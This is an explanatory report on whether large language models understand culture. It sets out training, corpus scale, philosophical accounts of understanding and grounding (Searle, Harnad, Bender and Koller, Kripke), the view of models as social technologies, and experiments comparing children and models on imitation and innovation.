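# Whether large language models understand the culture they have read

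## What the question asks

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text and then, through further training, to hold conversations and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek all run on LLMs. The text these models learn from includes a sizeable share of what people have published online, and much of it concerns how people live: court judgments, sermons, recipes, advice columns, jokes and family arguments. Models can talk about all of this fluently, but philosophers, psychologists, anthropologists and computer scientists disagree about whether they understand any of it. The dispute has practical consequences because some judges, survey researchers and ordinary users now ask models what words mean, what the public thinks and what is right.

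Experiments can settle part of the disagreement, but much of it comes from the wording. "Model", "culture" and "understand" can each mean several things, and two people who use them in different senses can reach opposite answers from the same evidence.

### How a model is made

An LLM handles text as tokens, strings of characters that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common program that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with a number. The network turns each number into a vector, a long list of values that encodes what the token might mean, and then revises the vector based on the tokens around it. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment. If "baseball" appears earlier in the passage, the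 revision removes the animal features. The mechanism that revises the vectors is called attention, and the network design that relies on it is called the transformer.

The model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which a good model puts most of its probability on "be". During pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm compares the network's prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers attached to its connections, to reduce the error. After trillions of these predictions, the result is a base model, which continues text plausibly, one token at a time, but cannot reliably follow an instruction or keep up a conversation.

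Post-training deals with that. Developers train the base model on example prompts with good responses. Human raters also compare its outputs, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also trains its models to follow written principles. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) describes a more elaborate process for its DeepSeek-V4 models. It trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, first on worked examples and then with rewards for good results. It then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists do.

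Both stages of training affect how a model handles culture. Most of what a model can say about mourning customs in Ghana comes from pretraining. The tone it takes with someone in mourning probably comes more from the manners of the people who wrote the examples and ranked the answers.

An LLM's training objective, predicting tokens, doesn't fully describe what the trained network does, and post-training also optimises the network for other things. Some critics nevertheless conclude from the training procedure that an LLM only predicts tokens, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Their point rebuts one quick argument against understanding, but it doesn't show that LLMs understand.

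### How much a model reads

Developers seldom publish exact figures for their training text. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, and found only one that disclosed the data mixture, token count and computing budget together. European Union law now requires developers to publish a summary of training content, but the official form offers only broad ranges. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) selects the highest range for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens", which has no upper limit. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, graded 38 of these summaries and gave most of them a C for transparency in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026).

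DeepSeek is more open and says it trained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion tokens. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is three-quarters of a word per token, which lets us convert that figure into reading time for a person who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, every day of the year.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the training text | 33 trillion tokens × 0.75 | 24.75 trillion |
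| Words a person reads in a year | 250 × 60 minutes × 8 hours × 365 days | 43.8 million |
| Years of reading | 24.75 trillion ÷ 43.8 million | about 565,000 |

A person who kept this up for seventy years of each lifetime would need about 8,000 lifetimes. The estimate is rough because the ratio of words to tokens varies between languages and between the programs that split text into tokens. DeepSeek also says that code and mathematics are core components of the corpus. Even if only one token in ten came from writing about human life, reading that portion would take about 800 lifetimes. The breadth is partly deliberate, since DeepSeek enlarged the multilingual part of its corpus to capture more "long-tail knowledge across different cultures".

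Children learn from far less language. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), a study of how small models acquire grammar, estimates that an English-speaking child receives roughly 100 million words in total by about age twelve. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) uses the same figure, and gives 10 million for the first two to five years. Nobody knows these quantities precisely. The published estimates that *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) collects for children up to age five range from 6 million to 60 million words. By college age, the average person has encountered about 350 million words, according to *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026).

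DeepSeek's training text is therefore about 250,000 times as large as what a twelve-year-old has taken in. The person reading eight hours a day would get through the child's total in under two and a half years.

The ratio does not mean that the model must know a culture better than the child does, and it may suggest the opposite. A twelve-year-old already knows a great deal about how to behave at her grandmother's table, and she can hardly have learned all of it from so few words. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* warns that comparing token counts with word counts can mislead, because people meet language in surroundings rich in context, while LLMs get the raw text. This difference has narrowed a little since models began to train on other media. GPT-6 Astra's training data include over a billion images and over a million hours each of audio and video, though OpenAI says that it used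 the audiovisual material through captions, transcripts and similar text.

### Facts, norms and meanings

In this report, culture is what the members of a group share. It has three layers: facts about the group's life, unwritten norms of conduct, and the meanings people give to acts and works.

A Japanese funeral has all three layers. The facts are that guests bring money in a special envelope and the family usually sends a gift in return. One norm is to prefer used banknotes, since new ones might suggest that the giver had prepared for the death. Suppose an envelope arrives from a brother who has not spoken to the family in twenty years. The widow may take it as an apology or an insult, and telling which requires knowing what the act means to the people involved. An encyclopaedia covers the facts and a good etiquette guide covers the norms, but the meaning, which anthropologists try to capture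 in thick description, is much harder to look up.

Research on LLMs has mostly left such distinctions implicit. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) surveys some 90 papers published between 2020 and 2024 and reports that none explicitly defined "culture", and that at most a paper described it in very general terms, such as a group's way of life. Instead, the papers used datasets, such as a test about food or a questionnaire about values, to represent the culture as a whole. They usually identified the people concerned by region (37 papers), by language (35) or by both (17).

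Adilazuarda and colleagues find this strategy sensible because no practical definition is available, and ask only that researchers say which facet they are measuring. This matters for interpreting the results. Knowing what Indonesians eat at a wedding is evidence of how a model does with the first layer, but it doesn't establish how the model would do with the second or third. Readers can miss that difference when a headline refers only to "cultural understanding".

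### Does S understand T?

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) offers the most useful tool for sorting out the remaining term. It proposes that every claim in this area should take the form "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is the target to be understood.

S should be specified more carefully than it usually is. It could be LLMs as a class, one particular trained model, that model with a search engine, or the model and its human user together. A person can handle a Kenyan negotiation with a Kenyan colleague advising her by phone, even if she couldn't do it alone, and good instructions can help a model in much the same way. Each layer of each culture is a separate T, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

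That leaves the verb. Chen and colleagues approach it through two imaginary programs, LOOK-UP and EQUATION. Each takes a number of seconds and returns the distance that an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP holds a table of past observations and reads off the answer. EQUATION computes

d = ½ × g × t²

where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. For two seconds it returns 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, so its answers can miss what real objects do, whereas LOOK-UP's entries record what they did. On the same test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION 76%.

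Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who accept both scores but disagree about whether LOOK-UP or EQUATION better understands falling objects. Dr Benchmark thinks that performance on the test is at least part of understanding, so she favours LOOK-UP. Dr Decode treats the score as indirect evidence about what is going on inside, and favours EQUATION because it captures something of the process that produces the distances. Running the test again would not settle the disagreement, because they differ over whether performance constitutes understanding or is only evidence of it.

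Dr Decode holds a model-based account, on which understanding a subject means having the right internal representations of it. EQUATION represents distance as depending on the square of time, whereas LOOK-UP has only pairs of numbers. One problem for this account is that it is unclear which internal features count and how to detect them, since current techniques for reading a network's internals are limited and sometimes unreliable. Another is that few teachers would say a student understands Newton's law of gravitation if he keeps misapplying it, even if his brain somehow encodes it.

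Cases like his lead people towards an ability-based account, on which understanding is the ability to do the right things with a subject. Dr Benchmark holds a crude version of this account. Most researchers who set benchmarks care about more than the items on the list, and an ability that counts has to extend to new cases. Given 2.5 seconds, a value missing from the table, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP has nothing to return. An ability-based account that requires generalisation therefore also ranks EQUATION higher, for a different reason. Its own weakness is the inference from observed successes to a general ability. EQUATION's success in a vacuum, for example, doesn't settle whether it understands falling objects in general or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. Scores also lose their value as evidence once developers start to train for the test.

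A real system can meet one account of understanding without meeting the other. Chen and colleagues cite a network that learned from records of taxi journeys and predicted routes well, although the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets. A model might likewise answer etiquette questions correctly while its overall picture of the society makes no sense. A quiz would not reveal this unless someone designed it to, and Adilazuarda and colleagues found no study of culture that examined the models' internal workings. On a model-based account, then, the literature up to 2024 had offered only indirect evidence.

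What an exam mark shows about understanding depends on who took the exam. Chen and colleagues suggest that a high mark on the bar exam is good evidence of legal understanding in a law graduate, because in people it plausibly goes along with relevant knowledge, experience and ability. GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored in the top tenth. Its mark is weaker evidence of understanding, because the model had no legal experience and the exam may not have measured its ability to generalise in the way it measures a person's.

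### Two further demands

Some people would not say that a system understands, even if it has the right representations and abilities, unless it meets a further condition. Chen and colleagues distinguish two such conditions.

The causal-history requirement is that a representation or ability be connected in the right way to the thing understood. An AI therapist might get to know a patient, Alex, over many sessions. Another woman, Alex B., is so similar that sessions with her would have left the system in exactly the same state, but it has never met her. Anyone who says that the therapist understands Alex but not Alex B. is relying on history, because nothing else distinguishes the two cases. A model is connected to a culture through the people who wrote about it and, lately, through other models. OpenAI lists text generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the training material for GPT-6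 Astra. Chen and colleagues observe that such synthetic text can improve performance but weakens the link to the world.

Under the experience requirement, a person can understand something only if they have had the relevant feelings or sensations. Chen and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that the girl does not know what love is. The daughter can use the word well, but her mother means that she has not yet had the experiences that go with it. Experience might matter only as a means, however. Perhaps a person has to fall in love to form an adequate internal model of love, and understanding love consists in having that model. Whether anything else, including reading, could produce the same model would then be a separate question. This requirement is the hardest to test because there is no widely accepted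 way to measure experience.

Chen and colleagues do not choose among the accounts, and they allow that "understand" may have several legitimate senses. In *On Travelling Concepts*, Stokhof (2025) draws on Wittgenstein to take a similarly pluralist view of what the word means when people apply it to generative AI. On any of these accounts, understanding comes in degrees, so a given system may only partly understand a given target.

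### Is a model just a very large table?

A well-known early version of LOOK-UP comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 described a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by searching a database of all possible exchanges and returning the matching reply. The example suggests that something could converse well and understand nothing, as does John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages from a rulebook. If LLMs worked like Block's machine, then on most of the accounts above we would have reason to doubt that they understand.

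Large language models do not literally store the text they were trained on. Anthropic states that its models "do not store text like a database", and DeepSeek's figures independently support the same conclusion. Its larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, or about one for every 20 tokens of training text. Recording 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 340 bits, but the model stores most of its parameters in 4 bits each. Compressing the text would narrow that gap but not close it. Millière and Buckner add that LLMs memorise some passages word for word but also produce text found nowhere in their training data.

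A system that goes beyond its stored examples may still succeed only when a new case closely resembles many old ones. Sceptics point out that small changes in the wording of a task sometimes make a model's performance collapse. Much has been written about well-known wedding customs, but there may be little text resembling a quarrel between two particular families over one wedding. Millière and Buckner caution that failures also need careful interpretation, since a model can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

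### Five positions

Five positions have emerged on whether models understand culture. The first is that text alone cannot supply meaning, because words get their meaning from grounding, a connection to things outside language through perception, action or other speakers. The second is that models are like libraries and the printing press, which pass on what people know without understanding it. The third, which draws on sociology and anthropology, is that one comes to understand a culture only by taking part in it, among members who correct one's mistakes. The fourth is that someone who has never loved, feared or grieved cannot understand what people have written about those feelings. Finally, some researchers think that models do understand culture, but only in part and in their own way, with strengths and gaps that differ from a person's.

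## The view that text alone cannot supply meaning

Philosophers and linguists have argued for more than four decades that neither people nor machines could learn meaning from text alone. Their argument has four steps and applies to text-only models of any size.

1. A text-only model has access to linguistic form, that is, to marks and the patterns in which they occur.
2. Knowing what words mean requires knowing how they connect to something outside language, such as objects, events or what a speaker is trying to do.
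3. Form does not reveal that connection to a learner who has no prior hold on it.
4. A text-only model therefore cannot learn what words mean.

If the argument succeeds, a model trained only on text does not understand weddings or funerals, even if it has read trillions of words about them. The conclusion follows from the premises, so critics have to reject at least one premise.

### The room and the dictionary

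John Searle first aimed his Chinese Room argument at a program that used knowledge of social customs. In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote software that answered questions about simple stories using a script, a stored outline of what normally happens in a setting such as a restaurant. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) gives the example of a man whose hamburger arrives burnt and who storms out without paying or leaving a tip. The story leaves out whether he ate the hamburger, but a program of this kind could answer, as a person would, that he did not. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story.

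Searle imagines doing the program's work by hand in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, but he receives three batches of Chinese writing, with English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. He doesn't know that the batches are a script, a story and some questions. By following the rules, he produces answers as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and to someone outside the room both sets of answers look equally good, but he understands only the English. Searle concludes that running the right program cannot be enough for understanding, because he has everything the computer has and still doesn't understand the Chinese. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and says he understands German less well than French, but he puts the computer's understanding at zero.

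Searle had tried the example on AI researchers and printed their objections with his answers. According to the systems reply, the man is only one component, and the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Others proposed a program that simulates every firing neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the neurons with water pipes whose valves the man opens and closes, and finds no understanding there either. A third group pointed out that we judge other people's understanding by their behaviour too. Searle replies that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we can tell that they do.

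Searle's reply that the man could memorise the rules relies on an intuition that weakens with scale. Reading out the 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek's larger V4 model, at one a second, would take the man about 50,000 years. Someone who could hold all that in his head and apply it would be unlike anyone we have met, and what he noticed about himself would be poor evidence about the process as a whole. Searle also stipulates that the answers are perfect, which is all that an ability-based account of understanding requires. His example mainly persuades people who already think that understanding is more than an ability.

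Ten years later, the psychologist Stevan Harnad tried to specify what the man in the room lacks and how a machine might get it. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) describes someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each entry leads to other entries, and the reader can keep looking up words without ever learning what any of them is about. Someone who already speaks another language would find the task very hard but possible. Codebreakers have done something similar with ancient scripts by drawing on a first language and their experience of the world. Someone with no language and only the dictionary could never begin. Harnad thinks a purely symbolic program is in that position, and that any meaning its symbols have is parasitic on the meanings in its users' heads.

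His remedy is to tie a basic set of words to perception. A learner needs internal copies of what reaches her senses to tell one horse from another. She also needs detectors for the features that horses share and mules lack, and the word "horse" then names whatever those detectors pick out. Once "horse" and "stripes" are tied to perception in this way, she can learn "zebra" from a description.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad directed his argument only at symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates symbols by explicit rules, whereas Searle's argument also covers neural networks. Harnad even expected neural networks to provide the feature detectors. But those networks would have learned from the senses, while a text-only LLM learns only from text, which amounts to a very large dictionary.

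Harnad still holds that view. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a long conversation with GPT-4, he admits to surprise at how well the model performs but maintains that it does not understand. He and his colleagues have also estimated how many words a reader must already know to learn all the others from definitions alone. They treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word to every word it helps to define, and looked for the smallest set of words from which all the others could be reached. About 1,000 words are enough, and many different sets of that size work. People have to learn one such set by dealing with the things the words name and finding out when they have got one wrong. They can learn the rest from definitions, including abstract words such as "democracy".

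In Harnad's view, a definition helps only someone who already understands the words in it, so an LLM that doesn't understand the first thousand words can't understand any of the others either. He grants that GPT-4 can explain a new word to a human reader, who then understands it, but a printed dictionary can do the same.

### The octopus and the parrot

Searle and Harnad were writing about programs that someone had supplied with rules, whereas LLMs learn from examples. In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a learner given only form has "a priori no way to learn meaning".

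*To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate that followed, describes Bender and Koller's thought experiment in detail. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, studies the messages for as long as it likes, and then cuts B off and replies in B's place. The octopus may manage small talk. But then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion, or writes that an angry bear is chasing her and she needs advice on what to do with some sticks she has grabbed. The octopus has never encountered coconuts, bears or sticks, and Bender and Koller expect it to fall back on vague, probable-sounding replies.

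Searle assumed that the man in the room would answer perfectly, but Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They gave GPT-2, a model from 2019, prompts about a bear attack and some simple arithmetic. It did badly at both, and they suggested that no pure language model could do simple arithmetic. The blogger Gwern Branwen then gave several of their prompts to GPT-3, which got the arithmetic right and, after some coaxing, produced reasonable advice about the bear. The suggestion about arithmetic was therefore wrong. GPT-2's failures were weak evidence anyway, because a base model produces a plausible continuation of its prompt, and a text that opens with a bear attack could plausibly continue as a short story instead of advice.

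Bender replied that the story was meant to show what is missing from the octopus's input, and so from a language model's, not to settle whether the octopus could fool A. Koller, however, held that unrestricted communication would eventually expose a learner that had only form. That claim sets no time limit, so no run of successes could refute it. LLMs now reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, but a defender of the octopus argument can always ask for a longer conversation. If the story predicts no particular failure, it illustrates the claim that meaning requires something outside form but provides no evidence for it.

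In 2021 Bender and her co-authors gave the position its best-known name when they called an LLM a "stochastic parrot". *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains the phrase as a system that joins linguistic forms by probability, without reference to meaning. Unlike the octopus example, the phrase describes real models, but it adds no new premise. Bender's explanation of why models seem to understand adds more. People who see words in a language they know cannot help seeing meaning in them, even when they know that simple rules produced the words. Computer scientists call this the ELIZA effect, after a 1960s chatbot. It is a good reason to distrust the feeling that a model has understood us, though we would feel this just as strongly if the model had understood.

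Specialists remain divided. In a 2022 survey, about half of the researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Van Duijn and colleagues, who cite the survey, think that neither "stochastic parrot" nor "full understander" fits the evidence, based partly on studies of what models represent internally.

### Reference at second hand

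We can talk about Napoleon even though nobody alive has met him. The philosopher Saul Kripke developed a theory in which a name refers through a causal chain. Someone names a child, other people learn the name from them, and later speakers learn it from those people. A speaker at the end of the chain may know almost nothing about Napoleon, or have mostly false beliefs about him, and still refer to him.

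In a 2024 paper that Millière and Buckner discuss, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this to LLMs. If a model counts as part of the linguistic community, its "Napoleon" can refer to Napoleon, because the chain runs through the people who wrote the training text. The same goes for "strawberry", since some of those people had eaten strawberries. On this view, a learner inherits the connection between words and the world and doesn't have to discover it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that the right patterns of co-occurrence, caused in the right way, may be all that grounding requires. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) is more critical of this dependence on people, arguing that humans solved the grounding problem and that LLMs get round it by using the results, to which they can add only errors.

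On Kripke's account, speakers who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people they got it from. Someone who calls her dog Napoleon does not intend this, so she starts a new chain. It is unclear whether a model can intend anything, and critics such as Gary Ostertag have raised this objection. Bender and Koller's objection is broader, because they count what a speaker wants to achieve in the world by saying something (communicative intent) as part of meaning itself.

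Millière and Buckner describe several ways around the condition that a speaker must intend to use a name as others have used it. Koch argues that a model's design can stand in for this intention, because developers build the model to continue existing usage. Pepp drops the condition and holds that mechanical repetition can pass on a name's reference. Lederman and Mahowald hold that a model's output inherits its meaning from the human text behind it, but they raise a difficulty for their own view. A model can draw a figure with typed characters and invent names for its parts, and these new names have no earlier human use from which to inherit a reference. They suggest attributing intentions to the model if that gives the most workable explanation of its behavior.

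Inherited reference, if it works, means that a model's sentences are about something and can be true or false. That is enough to rebut the charge that they are meaningless, and it may satisfy the causal-history requirement, but it does not show that the model understands them. A photocopied biography also refers to Napoleon, and nobody thinks that the photocopier understands him. Emma Borg takes roughly this position. She holds that the outputs have content because the model defers to the linguistic community, but that the model lacks the "original intentionality" needed for conscious understanding.

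### Meaning as a web of concepts

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) question whether meaning depends on reference. We understand "perpetual motion machine" although none exist, and "justice" although nobody can point at it. They hold that a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts, a view known as conceptual role semantics. Understanding "widow", for example, means being ready to infer that a woman was married, that her spouse has died and that she is free to marry again. People reveal these relations when they write, so a model could learn them from text.

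Harnad's view can account for abstract words. Nobody can point at democracy, but a reader can follow its definition to other words, and their definitions to others, until she reaches words she learned through direct contact with the things they name. Abstract words would then still depend on that contact, sometimes through a long chain of definitions.

The theory itself also has problems, which Millière and Buckner list. If every link contributes to a word's meaning, two people who disagree about whether widows should remarry mean different things by "widow", and it is hard to say what they disagree about. Relations among words also don't obviously settle what would make a sentence true. Ned Block's original version gave concepts a role between sensory input and behaviour, neither of which a text-only model has in any straightforward sense. Finally, an association is weaker than an inference.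 "Widow" appears near "black" and "spider", but a model that has only learned such frequencies does not yet treat one conclusion as correct and another as a mistake.

These objections count against conceptual role as a complete theory of meaning. Conceptual role could still account for most of the meaning of some words, and many of the words that matter in a culture are good candidates.

### Images, sound and action

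The argument concerns models that have only text. Leading models such as GPT-6 Astra now learn from images too, though Astra's audio and video still reached it as text. Models also act, and one that deletes a file and then cannot open it has received some feedback from the world about the word "delete". Van Duijn and colleagues note that such feedback weakens the premise of the octopus story, but that most of it reaches the model as text and changes the weights only if developers use the record for further training. They know of no study that has tested whether acting changes how a model represents meaning.

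Searle and Harnad disagree about how much a robot body would help a computer understand language. In 1980 Searle considered putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. He imagines himself in the robot's head, where some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera and others move the legs, and he still understands nothing. Cameras and microphones supply "just more Chinese", as *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) sums up his position. Harnad thinks the Chinese Room argument doesn't work against such a robot. Searle could carry out any computation by hand and report that he gained no understanding from it, but he could not become the whole robot that way, because sensing and moving are physical processes, not just computation. For Harnad, a robot that could say and do everything a person can would have grounded its words, though it might still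 lack the feeling of understanding.

His figure of 1,000 words makes images look promising. A model that can pick out horses, bread and rain in photographs partly meets his requirement for many of the words it needs, but it hasn't dealt with those things and learned from the consequences, which he also requires.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that predicting text does not by itself give a model's internal states the function of tracking the world, but that later training on human preferences can, because raters reward correct answers. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, doubts that this stage matters much, since earlier GPT models handled meaning in similar ways without it. However, that similarity is in performance, while Mollo and Millière's claim is about the function of internal states, which could differ between two models that perform alike.

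### What a marriage vow is made of

Almost all these arguments use examples like strawberries and bears, which, unlike marriages, would exist even if nobody had ever spoken. The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that saying certain words in the right circumstances is a way of doing something, and gave a wedding vow as one example.

In the Church of England's traditional marriage service, each partner promises "to have and to hold" the other. A model that has read the prayer book has the actual words of this vow, whereas reading about strawberries gives it only descriptions of them. Much of what turns the vow into a marriage is also text, including the law on who may marry, who may officiate and how many witnesses must be there.

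If two actors recite wedding vows word for word on stage, they are not married, and a model can work out why from the written rules without having seen a wedding. The rules also explain why they are still not married if the play's director turns out to be a priest. For questions like these, the conceptual-role view looks right. "Spouse", "witness" and "annulment" get their meaning from the rules that connect them, and someone who has mastered those rules understands a large part of what marriage is. The view fits *Hamlet* even better, because there is no real prince to check the play against. It fits insults less well, because the same word can be affectionate between friends, and a transcript often leaves out the tone of voice and the twenty years of friendship.

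*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* distinguishes three kinds of grounding, which helps show where text falls short. The first comes through the senses and bodily action, the second through reliable channels of information from the world, and the third through taking part in a community whose members give each other reasons.

Understanding the marriage vow requires the senses because of what it promises. "In sickness" may turn out to mean eleven years of lifting someone out of the bath. The promise is made in words, but the bath and the lifting are physical, so a text-only model has the same problem with them as it had with the strawberry. On Harnad's account, the words of the vow, like any others, trace back to some that a person learns through contact with the things they name.

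Text conveys information about the world but distorts it, because people tend to write down what is unusual and leave out what everyone knows, a habit called reporting bias. *To Dissect an Octopus* mentions black sheep, which appear in print more often than their numbers warrant. The same bias probably affects writing about marriage. A bad marriage may lead to court papers, letters to an advice column and a novel, while a happy one of forty years may leave only a few anniversary cards. A model can partly correct for this, since people also write about the bias, but it has to infer the ordinary case from a record that favours the exceptions.

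A vow binds people because their community holds them to it. When a model outputs the words, nobody has promised anything. Yet a Catholic priest who has officiated at hundreds of weddings may never have made a marriage vow himself, and few people would say he doesn't understand it. Like the couples, he makes other promises, sometimes breaks them, and hears about it from the people he has let down. If understanding a vow requires that kind of life, training a model on another billion images would not bring it any closer to understanding one.

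## The view that models transmit culture as libraries and print do

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley who studies how children learn, thinks an LLM gives people access to what other people have written, as a library does. She thinks most people who argue about what an LLM understands have mistaken the kind of thing it is. On her view, a model's output can still mean something, just as the books in a library are meaningful even though the library doesn't understand them.

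In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans compare models with writing, print and internet search, which changed how people pass on what they know, and with markets and bureaucracies, which let very large numbers of strangers coordinate. On this account, a person who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's drafts. The chat window makes this feel like a conversation with one helper, but people have long used invented characters, from Anansi to Peter Rabbit, to pass on information.

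Farrell and colleagues say that models lack what makes humans and other animals intelligent agents. Agents perceive a changing world and act on it, revise their picture of it as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. A model only samples text and has no conception of truth or falsity, so it makes things up. Farrell and colleagues accept that some future artificial system could be an agent, but they don't expect larger versions of current models to become one. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, says that worrying about this makes as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues going feral.

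Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as social technology*, call it a "category error" to think of models as self-motivated agents in the making. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that asking whether Claude understands Ghanaian funerals is as confused as asking whether the British Library does. That conclusion also needs the premise that only agents can understand anything. EQUATION, the imaginary program that computes how far an object falls, has no goals and never revises itself, yet Dr Decode can sensibly say that it understands falling objects better than a table does. Someone may insist that understanding takes more than that, but calling the program a technology doesn't prove them right.

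### Coarse-graining

Farrell and Shalizi's main tool is the idea of a coarse-graining, a simplified representation meant to keep the key features of something complicated and drop the rest. The price of wheat is one example. A drought, a dock strike and a new mill all affect it, and a baker can respond to the price without hearing about any of them. Similarly, macaques exchange signals of submission, which give the troop a rough shared picture of who would beat whom, so no animal has to remember every fight. Such summaries are lossy, meaning that nobody can use them to reconstruct everything that went into them.

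On this view, an LLM is a coarse-graining of its training text, so some detail is lost. Shalizi attributes part of this loss to how a model answers a prompt that nobody has written before. It treats the prompt as similar to passages it was trained on, which means ignoring some of the differences between them. For example, letters of condolence from two villages might differ in a single phrase, and a model that treats them as alike could drop the one phrase that the mourners would have noticed.

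Models handle rare cases worst. Developers train a model to do well on average, so it loses some accuracy on unusual material to gain accuracy on common material, and its output may not show when the material is unfamiliar. This is bad for small communities, and researchers have since measured how much models flatten the differences between whole societies.

In the 2026 paper, Farrell and Shalizi also ask who gains from what a summary leaves out. Nineteenth-century Chicago grain merchants sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators learned to mix just enough good wheat into poor wheat for the mixture to qualify for a better grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how. People harmed by an LLM's simplifications may find the harm even harder to explain, because the distinctions the model leaves out may not correspond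 to anything we have words for.

Translation raises a similar problem. The branches of the US military use different jargon, and Farrell and Shalizi think LLMs are very good at translating from one branch's jargon to another's. But some differences in wording reflect differences in how the branches work, and a smooth translation can hide these until an operation goes wrong. A model could also hide differences when it explains a Japanese funeral in terms that an English reader finds natural.

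A coarse-graining may still amount to understanding. EQUATION is a coarse-graining, since it leaves out air resistance, and a grandmother's grasp of her family's customs also leaves out a great deal. Capturing the key features of a subject and how they depend on one another is close to what understanding requires on a model-based account. It is harder to settle what an LLM has summarised. Farrell and Shalizi say it is text, and an LLM could summarise what people wrote about their weddings well but still give a poor account of the weddings themselves.

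### Imitation and discovery

Gopnik bases her own case on the difference between imitation, which spreads what somebody already knows, and innovation, which adds something new through contact with the world. Imitation can include small extensions, as when someone who has reached a shelf with a short ladder infers that a taller one will reach a higher shelf. Larger discoveries require an understanding of cause and effect. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, predicted that models trained on text and images would be good at imitation and poor at innovation.

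In one test by Yiu and colleagues, a person has to draw a circle without a compass. The choices are a ruler, which people associate with compasses, a teapot with a round base, and a stove. To test imitation, the researchers asked which object goes best with a compass, and the expected answer was the ruler. To test innovation, they asked which object could be used to draw the circle, and the answer was the teapot. They gave a series of these problems to 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models, and asked each model every question six times with the options in different orders.

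| Who answered | Chose the associated object (imitation) | Chose the object that would work (innovation) |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (2023 version) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

The oldest of the three OpenAI models, text-davinci-003, did far worse on innovation than the one in three expected from guessing, presumably because it often chose the ruler. GPT-4 was only nine points behind the children, less than twice the combined standard error, so a different set of problems might have closed the gap. Scores rose from 9% to 76% across the three models, so the early failure doesn't look like a fixed limit on what such training can produce. Yiu and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-4 owed its lead over the other models to images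 or to human feedback.

Their other test used a "blicket detector", a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks or combinations of blocks are on it. Four-year-olds played with the machine and worked out the rule. The researchers then described the children's trials in words to ChatGPT and two Google models, PaLM and LaMDA, and asked questions such as whether the red block was a blicket. The models failed to find the rule. The comparison favoured the children, who chose their own experiments while the models received only a report. Some models also had an advantage, since they cited the researchers' earlier articles about blickets as the source of their answers.

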